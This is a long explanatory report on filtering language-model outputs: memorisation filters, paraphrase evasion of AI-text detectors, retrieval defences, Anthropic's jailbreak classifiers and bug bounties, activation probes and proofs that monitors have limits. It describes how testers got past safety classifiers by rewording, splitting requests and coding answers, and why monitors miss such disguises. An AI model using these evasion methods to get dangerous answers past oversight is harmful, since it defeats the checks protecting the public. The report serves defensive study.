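In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested Copilot with its blocking filter switched on. Copilot stopped before completing a famous function from the video game Quake, but when they asked for the function in a superficially different style, it wrote all of it in that style. They also gave Copilot the openings of widely copied texts without trying to evade the filter. In several cases the continuation got through because it contained a small error or a change in capitals or spacing. They didn't measure how often this happened, and GitHub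 may have improved the filter since.

### A perfect filter for exact copies

GitHub doesn't publish its algorithm or Copilot's training data, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own filter, MemFree, for the language model GPT-Neo, whose training data is public. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and MemFree checks each token.

1. The model proposes the next token.
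2. The filter joins it to the nine tokens before it and looks up that run of ten in a store of runs from the training data.
3. If the run is there, the model has to use its next most likely token instead, and the filter checks again.

The store is a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses an item somebody has put in it but occasionally reports one that nobody has. For N items and a false-positive rate p, it needs

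−N × ln(p) / (ln 2)² bits.

A Bloom filter with a false-positive rate of 1% uses about 9.6 bits per run of text, however long the runs are. Ippolito and colleagues stored only runs that occurred at least ten times in the roughly 800 gigabytes of training data. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, which is enough for about 1.3 billion runs at that rate.

They then gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and let it write 50 more. Many of the passages appear repeatedly in the data, which makes models especially likely to memorise them. The largest version of the model completed more than 12,000 of the passages word for word without the filter, and four with it. The filter missed those four because they were too rare in the training data to be in its store.

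But the continuations still resembled the originals. Ippolito and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared words and short phrases. With the filter on, the average score stayed around 0.6 for every size of model. They counted a text as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75, so the average can't be used to tell how many near-copies remained. Most of the closest matches they sampled were repetitive text or lists of numbers, which may not matter much. Others were ordinary prose that differed from the original by a synonym, a misspelling or punctuation.

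A filter that blocks only runs of ten matching tokens can miss a passage that is 90% copied. In a 50-token passage, changing every tenth token takes five changes and breaks every run of ten. Nobody had to look for these changes, because when the filter blocked the model's first choice of token, the second choice was often a close equivalent. The model then continued with the memorised text, so the filter was in effect producing near-duplicates that it couldn't detect.

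Shorter runs would catch more copying but also block more common phrases. Even with runs of ten tokens, a table that is wrong on 1% of look-ups will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of 50-token outputs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A false alarm is fairly harmless when it only leads the model to use a different word. Needless blocking is worse in other languages, because GPT-Neo's tokens were designed around English and ten of them may cover only a few words of Russian. In one set of Russian texts, 43% of the runs were in the store, compared with 1–5% in most of the English sets.

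### How much near-copying there is

Later research confirms that exact matching undercounts the passages a model can reproduce. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a 50-token passage as extractable if a model, given the text before it, had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, 1.42% were extractable word for word from the model OLMo 2 32B. Allowing up to five token edits raised this to 2.57%.

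The gap was also large for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, Meta's largest model of that generation. Of 4,324 extractable passages, 1,606 met the standard only when near-copies counted, and for 80% of those the chance of an exact copy was zero. However, a typical difference was a space after a dash. A filter that ignores spaces, as Copilot's does, would catch such a copy, so it would miss fewer than 1,606 of the passages.

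In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, and newer models have since replaced all four. The score counted only long, nearly continuous stretches of the original, which a filter that had a copy of the book and allowed for small differences should find easily. The high figures therefore suggest that the companies weren't comparing outputs with these books or weren't acting on the matches, but they don't show that matching can't work.

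Newer defences are better at preventing copied wording. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested MemFree and a new system, BloomScrub, on two sets of news articles. MemFree cut the longest run shared with the original from 542 characters to 73 in one set, but only from 314 to 164 in the other. BloomScrub cut it to 54 and 50. It finds quotations with a Bloom filter, has a model reword them and checks again. If a long quotation survives several rounds, BloomScrub can decline to answer, which guarantees that no long exact quotation appears in the output.

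Rewording is a sensible way to avoid copyright infringement, because copyright protects an author's expression and not the facts. A safety filter that did the same would be no use against dangerous instructions, because it would give the user a paraphrase that still works.

Stopping a model from paraphrasing content is harder. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, trained small models to memorise five old novels and compared three defences. One defence almost eliminated exact copying on the main model, but 58% of the model's answers to permitted factual questions degenerated into repetition. Another let through only one of 200 answers that were too close in meaning to the book, mainly because it refused 84% of those questions.

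The test may be too strict, though. Its questions were about events in a novel, such as a character's first meeting with Dracula, and it flagged answers that resembled the relevant passage more than passages from unrelated books resemble each other. Almost any accurate answer would exceed that threshold. Alshehyari and colleagues say the threshold is a screening rule, not a legal judgement.

### What courts treat as a copy

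Judges have also faced the question of how closely a copy must match the original. A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, partly under a US law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. In 2024 the judge dismissed that part of the case because he read the law as applying only to identical copies, and the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The digital rights group EFF (2025) calls this requirement the "identicality rule". An appeals court heard the case in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit*, 2026).

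If the rule stands, a filter for exact copies covers most of a company's risk under that law. It doesn't cover ordinary copyright infringement, for which "substantial similarity" can be enough. When *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* appeared in February 2026, there was little case law on whether AI outputs infringe in this way, largely because plaintiffs hadn't produced good evidence of infringing outputs. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two US cases, against Anthropic and Meta, remarked on this gap. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both a model's outputs and the text memorised inside it can be infringing copies, but that ruling was under appeal in early 2026.

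In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predicted that courts will treat a model as containing a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. More than 100 lawsuits over generative AI were then pending in the US and elsewhere. Under that test, the number of attempts needed to extract a work would matter legally. Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to begin reproducing Harry Potter and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied on the first attempt.

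### Recognising AI-written text after a paraphrase

Teachers and publishers often want to know whether an AI wrote a text. Most detectors look for traces of how the text was written rather than searching stored text for a match. With a watermark, for example, the model slightly favours certain words as it writes, and the detector counts them. Another detector, DetectGPT, checks whether a language model assigns the text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it, which is usually the case for AI-written text.

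A paraphrase replaces many of the words that carry these traces. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a paraphrasing model and ran each AI-written text through it once. They set every detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts. When GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, wrote continuations of Wikipedia articles, paraphrasing them lowered DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% and the watermark's from 100% to 57.2%.

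As a defence, they proposed that the company running a model keep everything the model writes in a database and search it for the closest match to a suspect text. The table compares the methods on long answers to questions, again from GPT-2 XL and at a 1% false positive rate. The database held 3,000 answers.

| Method | Detected before paraphrase | Detected after the heaviest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
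| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| Search by meaning | 100% | 87.7% |
| Search by shared words | 100% | 97.8% |

In a larger test with 15 million stored outputs from another model, the search by shared words found 97.3% of paraphrases of book-style text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text.

### Trace-based detectors in 2026

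In recent evaluations, detectors that look for traces did worse when AI text was paraphrased. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which trained detectors that were almost perfect on unaltered AI text lost 12 to 13 percentage points when the text was translated, summarised or paraphrased. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) found that the combinations of detectors that performed best also declined the most when text was paraphrased.

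By contrast, paraphrasing made no real difference to Fast-DetectGPT's performance in one comparison in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026). The detector had a 95% chance of scoring a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, and a 96% chance when the machine text had been paraphrased. These figures aren't comparable with a detection rate at 1% false positives, which can be poor even when the detector ranks texts well overall.

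When the researchers in the same study paraphrased 100 machine texts themselves, the average score dropped from 4.56 to −0.50. This was slightly below the −0.24 average for untouched human texts, meaning the detector rated the paraphrased machine texts as a little more human. The choice of paraphrasing tool probably explains the difference from the earlier, more encouraging result, since a paraphrase carries the statistical patterns of whatever wrote it. A detector that relies on those patterns may identify the last tool to handle a text, but not where the content came from.

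### Why the search survives rewording

Suppose a store contains the sentence "In 1987 the Leeds museum bought fourteen clocks from a retired sailor." Someone rewrites it as "A former seaman sold the museum in Leeds fourteen timepieces in 1987." The longest run of words they share is "in 1987", so a filter that looks for long exact matches finds nothing. But both sentences contain "Leeds", "museum", "fourteen" and "1987", and few other sentences in the store will contain all four.

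Search by shared words takes advantage of this. The version Krishna and colleagues used, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Each changed word only lowers the score a little. Search by meaning goes further. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program then compares the suspect text's vector **a** with each stored vector **b**:

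similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program reports a match if the output's highest similarity to any stored text exceeds a threshold.

Comparing words worked better than comparing meanings, probably because many texts in the test answered the same questions. Two people who explain why the sky is blue will mean much the same thing, so a search by meaning has trouble telling a paraphrase from an independent answer. When Krishna and colleagues pooled answers from three models in one store, the search by meaning fell from 87.7% to 75.4%, while the search by words fell by less than three points.

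A teacher checking for copying would count a match with an independently written answer as a false alarm, but a filter for dangerous instructions should catch the same instructions whoever wrote them. Search by meaning may therefore suit such a filter better than these figures suggest, although it would also match harmless texts on the same subject, such as safety warnings. Neither kind of search would help much with text in a private code.

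This kind of search is also weak against repeated rewording. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing reduced the search's accuracy by 75%. It adds that nobody knows whether the texts kept their meaning. If they didn't, failing to match them was not an error.

### Storage, privacy and false matches

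Storing the output is the easiest part. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT produced a trillion tokens a month in 2023, based on about two billion monthly visits and 500 tokens per visit. At roughly five bytes per token, that is 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. An ordinary computer would take about 130 seconds to search a month's output, and a company could split the work between many machines.

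Accuracy at that scale is less certain. As with hash lists, a larger store produces more chance matches, so keeping false positives at 1% requires a stricter threshold. As the store grew from one million to 15 million outputs, detection of the Wikipedia-style paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 80.4%, or about 2.5 percentage points per doubling. If that rate continued up to two billion outputs, detection would fall to about 63%. The same calculation gives about 95% for the book-style text. These projections are crude, and only a company with a store that big could check them.

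Krishna and colleagues think that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high in practice. At that rate, a school that checked 2,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about 20 students. The method also works poorly on short texts, detecting fewer than a quarter of paraphrases that are 20 tokens long. Some false matches occur because the model has repeated human writing. If it has recited the Gettysburg Address to one user, the filter will flag Lincoln's words as AI-written. The company could reduce such errors by searching the training data as well.

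The privacy risk may be the hardest drawback to accept. Anyone who can check whether a text is in the store can test guesses about what other people discussed with the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of searches, giving only yes-or-no answers, and offering the service only to trusted users such as teachers. The first two measures would also slow down a person who keeps rewording a text until it passes. Unlike someone with PDQ, that person can't run the detector on their own computer, because only the company has the store.

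### Only what has been stored

A company's store contains only its own model's outputs, so a filter that searches it can't recognise an essay from a competitor's model or from a model that people run on their own computers. It also can't recognise outputs that the company has deleted. Better search can find looser rewordings of a stored text but, like a hash list, it can't find anything that has no counterpart in the store.

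About 99% of Copilot's suggestions match nothing in GitHub's index. This is mostly good news about copying, because code that resembles nothing public probably isn't a copy of public code. But it doesn't show that the suggestions are safe. A model can write a harmful answer that nobody has written before, and the search would return the same "no match" as for a harmless one. To catch that answer, a developer needs a monitor that evaluates the text itself.

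## Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous answers

Anthropic runs monitors of this kind on its Claude models, mainly to stop them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A person without scientific training would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use. Anthropic's own standard for its more capable models is that they be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" what they know about such weapons.

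Anthropic calls these monitors Constitutional Classifiers and published one design in January 2025 and another in January 2026. It changed the design after testers got past the first one with disguised answers, some of which made sense only when read with the rest of the conversation. Comparing the two designs therefore shows how much it helps to give a monitor the context it needs to understand a disguised text.

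### Written rules and invented examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of rules that allow explaining school chemistry but block helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The rules about permitted content are meant to limit false alarms, since a classifier trained only on what to block could easily learn to block chemistry in general.

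Anthropic has language models write the training examples, which avoids the shortage of real ones that Facebook had with its video classifier.

1. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category of the rules, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software rewrites these examples without changing their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks.
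3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. Anthropic adds harmless questions collected from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole set.

The second step matters most for detecting paraphrases. The classifier trains on the same content in many wordings, all with the same label, so relying on particular words helps little. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they added more kinds of rewriting.

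The 2025 design had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier scored the answer while Claude was still writing it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful:

p(t) = P(whole answer is harmful | first t tokens)

If p(t) passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. It couldn't take back text the user had already seen, and it didn't resume an answer once it had stopped. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained each p(t) separately, then gradually shifted to training the highest value reached so far, which decides whether an answer gets through.

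### The 2025 tests

The first prototype was too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, but it was still useful for testing. Of 405 people invited to attack it in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, 183 took an active part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

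In the best reports, testers mostly either reworded a question until it seemed innocent or drew out very long answers that gained points from the automatic grader through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. The grader was poor at assessing whether an answer to a reworded question still served the original purpose.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. The best tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of making a weapon. For a process with ten steps, the chance of detailed answers throughout would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because someone who has one will tend to succeed at every step. They present the calculation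 only as an illustration, which seems right.

An improved version of the classifiers was practical to use. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with about 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

People did better than the machine-written attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Encodings and harmless substitutes for harmful words were among the most successful approaches.

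The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them or investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

### Why the first design missed disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some testers split harmful material into pieces that looked innocent and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could have understood it without the rest of the conversation.

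Anthropic had partly foreseen the second problem and had trained the input classifier to block messages that tried to set up a code. But if the input classifier missed such a message, the output classifier could not compensate, because it never received the user's messages. In the custard example, it would have received an answer about pouring Tuesday over a crumble without the earlier message that explained what "Tuesday" meant.

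An exchange classifier first checks the user's message alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, each time together with everything that came before. This also helps with material that a user has split up, because the pieces often become recognisable when the model starts to reassemble them. Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier instead of training a new one, and found that it already worked well when they ran it on the answer too.

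Platforms can't easily copy this remedy, because a group can agree on a code word where moderators don't see it. But unless an AI model learned its code in training, the key is usually in the conversation, where an exchange classifier can read it too. The classifier may still miss the disguised content, because it is normally a smaller model than the one it monitors and may not be able to follow a code that the larger model can.

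### 13 failures against 2

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs in further bug bounties with eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Their version of the first design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a 53% lower rate.

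These are small counts for such a claim. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the first design, the expected number of failures in its test would have been

13 × 226,000 / 695,000 ≈ 4.2.

For rare, independent events with an average of 4.2, the chance of seeing two or fewer is

e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21.

A result this good would therefore occur by luck alone about 21% of the time. The calculation treats the old rate as exact, but that rate is estimated from only 13 events. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 25%.

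The failures probably weren't independent either, since a tester who finds one weakness may report several jailbreaks that use it. The classifiers also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first case and Claude Opus 4 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the difference in models mattered much, because earlier work had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

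Testers also took longer to find an effective jailbreak against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the first design got at least half the detail on all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But that is a single case, and the testers reported their own hours.

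The exchange classifier is plausibly better, because it has information the output classifier lacked. These two samples are too small to show how much better, or even to rule out no improvement.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the first design, because a larger model now had to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues cut the cost by checking in two stages. A classifier about a third as expensive read all the traffic and passed on anything suspicious, about 10% of it, to the full classifier. Per unit of traffic, with the full classifier's cost as 1, this comes to

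1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The saving was larger in practice because Anthropic also updated the models and made the software more efficient. Altogether, the two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

The first stage must miss few attacks, because the better classifier never checks an exchange that the first one has cleared. It can raise many false alarms, since a flag only leads to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests. Whether it also flags attacks nobody has tried yet depends on how much they resemble the old ones.

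In the bounty, this version had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, and no single jailbreak worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues mention only in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty figures therefore show what hundreds of volunteers achieved under the bounty's conditions. Better-equipped people achieved more, as did the hashing studies with larger query budgets.

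### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaced the cheap first classifier with something cheaper still. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. These normally serve only to produce the next word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks:

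z(t) = **w** · **a**(t) + b

Here **a**(t) denotes the activations at token t, and the probe learns **w** and b. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a moderately sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time during training, because a single odd token can produce a high score by accident. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when two conversations open with the same innocent chemistry question and only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards rating the shared opening 50% likely to be harmful, because half of its examples carry the label "harmful". The team instead weighted each position in proportion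 to e^z, where z is the averaged score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score, but a heavy one for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and a second signal helps only when that is true, as with the soundtracks of the Christchurch video. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

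Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a probe is also harder to fool, because attackers can influence what the model writes more easily than they can influence its internal activity. That would help particularly with disguised requests. If the guarded model has worked out what a coded request means, its activations should contain some trace of that meaning, even when a smaller classifier can't follow the code. The recorded exchanges can't establish that a probe is harder to fool, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to fool one, so the tests of the complete system are better evidence.

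In that system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Testers made 198,000 attempts to jailbreak the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

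| Design | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures expected at the first design's rate | Real traffic refused | Cost of the classifiers (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 4.2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 10.6 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.7 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

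Each of the three later designs had too few failures to prove much by itself. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, while the old rate would have produced between 18 and 19. If nothing had improved, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% or 5% of the time, allowing for chance in both counts. This is reasonable evidence that the later systems are better as a group.

The table doesn't show that reading both sides of the conversation caused the improvement, because the later systems also used newer classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed testers sample questions with the marking scheme. Those changes probably made the testers more effective, so the real improvement may be larger than the table suggests.

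A rate per query is also an odd measure of the risk, because it averages over everyone who took part. Most testers found nothing serious in the final system, but one found a serious jailbreak in 30 hours. That time should matter more than the average rate to a company worried about a determined attacker.

### What a refusal rate of 0.05% covers

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one in 2,000 queries, comes from real traffic. Anthropic ran the final system in the background from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that the probe escalated ended in a refusal.

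Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, but slightly more than the two versions in between.

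Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system refused, though Anthropic also calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, in which case the false positive rate is lower than 0.05%. The difference hardly matters for most users. The refusals will fall mainly on people who ask about chemistry and biology, and for them the rate must be higher than the average. Sharma and colleagues had already found that the first design's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

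### What a disguise costs the model

A model makes more mistakes on hard problems when it also has to disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude answered 74.2% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

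The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude beat guessing by about 49 percentage points without a jailbreak, but by only 7 under one jailbreak and 24 under the other. It lost most of its scientific ability under the first and about half under the second.

This is the closest equivalent for text to measuring how much an evader has damaged a picture. An attacker who gets a disguised answer past the classifier may have a wrong answer, and an amateur couldn't tell. This gives some protection even when the classifier fails.

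Cunningham and colleagues don't want to depend on this loss of accuracy, because it varied so much between two jailbreaks of the same general kind. Nobody had designed these two to preserve accuracy on exam questions, so attackers can probably find others that keep it above 49%. A more capable model may also cope better with the extra work, although two results from one model can't show that.

The exchange classifier is mainly meant to catch disguised answers that can only be understood alongside the rest of the conversation. Neither of the two jailbreaks used this kind of disguise, and how much it impairs the model has not been measured. It could well impair the model less than the two jailbreaks did, since replacing a few words with agreed substitutes seems easier than rewriting every word by a rule.

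### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Government testers often get more help than bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers could then see whether a change brought them closer to success, which an ordinary attacker can't. Such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often real attackers would find them.

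Britain's AI Security Institute has reported both progress and continuing failures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other. On 17 February 2026, about a month after Anthropic published the new design, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Anthropic's claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for its final system covered 1,736 hours of mostly human effort, and automation can make many more attempts practical.

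Anthropic seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all its bounty participants combined. It then compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October. Now that software can match hundreds of people, a bounty that ends without a serious finding is less reassuring.

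The most public test of 2026 involved different classifiers, which block dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way round its safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass yielded only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic added that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

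The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew, so the repair resembles adding a new variant to a hash list, although a classifier may also learn to catch related techniques. The new classifier had the usual side effect of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide "safety margin", meaning that Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. To soften the effect, Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

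Anthropic's argument that the Amazon finding was minor depends on judging how serious a jailbreak is as well as whether it works. Anthropic's draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks would score them by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would get the lowest rating, however reliably it works. This is sensible, but a company has an interest in giving low ratings to jailbreaks of its own products, so independent testers are still needed.

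Their access became less certain during the autumn. For the first time, Anthropic released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to Britain's institute, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later in September, Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

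## Telling harmful from harmless text once it is encoded

Anthropic's exchange classifiers read the whole conversation to find the key to a coded answer. A monitor that reads only the answer has a problem that better training can't solve, because the same words can carry a harmless or a harmful message.

### One text, two meanings

Suppose a family uses a monitor to stop anyone telling Ben about his surprise party. It should block "The party is on Saturday" and allow "Bring an umbrella". But Ben and his sister have privately agreed to swap the meanings of the two sentences. Ben therefore learns about the party when his sister sends "Bring an umbrella", but learns that it may rain when his father, who doesn't know the code, sends the same words.

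If the monitor sees only the words, it has to treat both messages alike. Let b be the probability that it blocks "Bring an umbrella". It then misses the sister's message with probability 1 − b and wrongly blocks the father's with probability b:

miss rate + false positive rate = (1 − b) + b = 1

Changing b reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A cleverer monitor would do no better, because the words don't indicate which meaning is intended. It would need other evidence, such as who sent the message or what the sender and recipient had agreed earlier.

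Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made a general argument of this kind about AI models:

1. A capable model can write its answer in any reversible code that the user specifies.
2. If a text is banned, its coded version should be banned too, provided the recipient can decode it.
3. Suppose the rules ban some texts and permit others. For any banned text and any permitted one, some reversible code turns the first into the second.
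4. The permitted text might therefore be a banned answer in code, and the recipient might know the code. By step 2, it should be banned.
5. The same goes for every permitted text, so the rules can only permit everything or nothing.

The argument depends on step 4, which bans a message merely because the recipient *might* know the code. This is the right standard for guaranteeing that no coded message gets through, but a monitor that can tolerate some errors can go by likelihood. If one in 10,000 people who send "Bring an umbrella" is using the code, allowing the sentence is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they studied worst cases and that AI developers may not be seeking guarantees.

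The umbrella code is also of limited use because Ben and his sister had to know both sentences in advance. Someone who asks a model for information doesn't yet know the answer, so they can't prepare an innocent sentence to stand for it. As Glukhov and colleagues point out, they need a general rule for encoding whatever the model writes. The strongest such rule is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a secret random key at least as long as the message. Without the key, the coded text is equally compatible with every message of the same length. But it also looks like random characters, so a monitor can detect that it isn't ordinary prose without being able to decode it.

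### What changes when the monitor sees the conversation

Glukhov and colleagues state that the all-or-nothing result doesn't apply to monitors that read both the user's messages and the answer. They also left out monitors that use a model's internal activity. Anthropic's final system reads both the messages and the answer, and uses a probe on the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't apply to it.

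A user can divide a task among several conversations or accounts so that no single exchange contains anything harmful. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) therefore argues that developers should consider what an answer could help someone work out, rather than whether the answer is itself dangerous. It also predicts that proper defences will make models less useful to ordinary users.

The other difficulty is that a monitor can't always predict what a user's instructions for encoding a text will produce. Such instructions are a kind of program, and Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out any method that can determine for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers may not be able to find or use the hard cases reliably.

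A later proof covers monitors that see both sides of an exchange. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time. Under that assumption, they prove that someone could construct a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient monitor can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the monitor runs for longer than the model.

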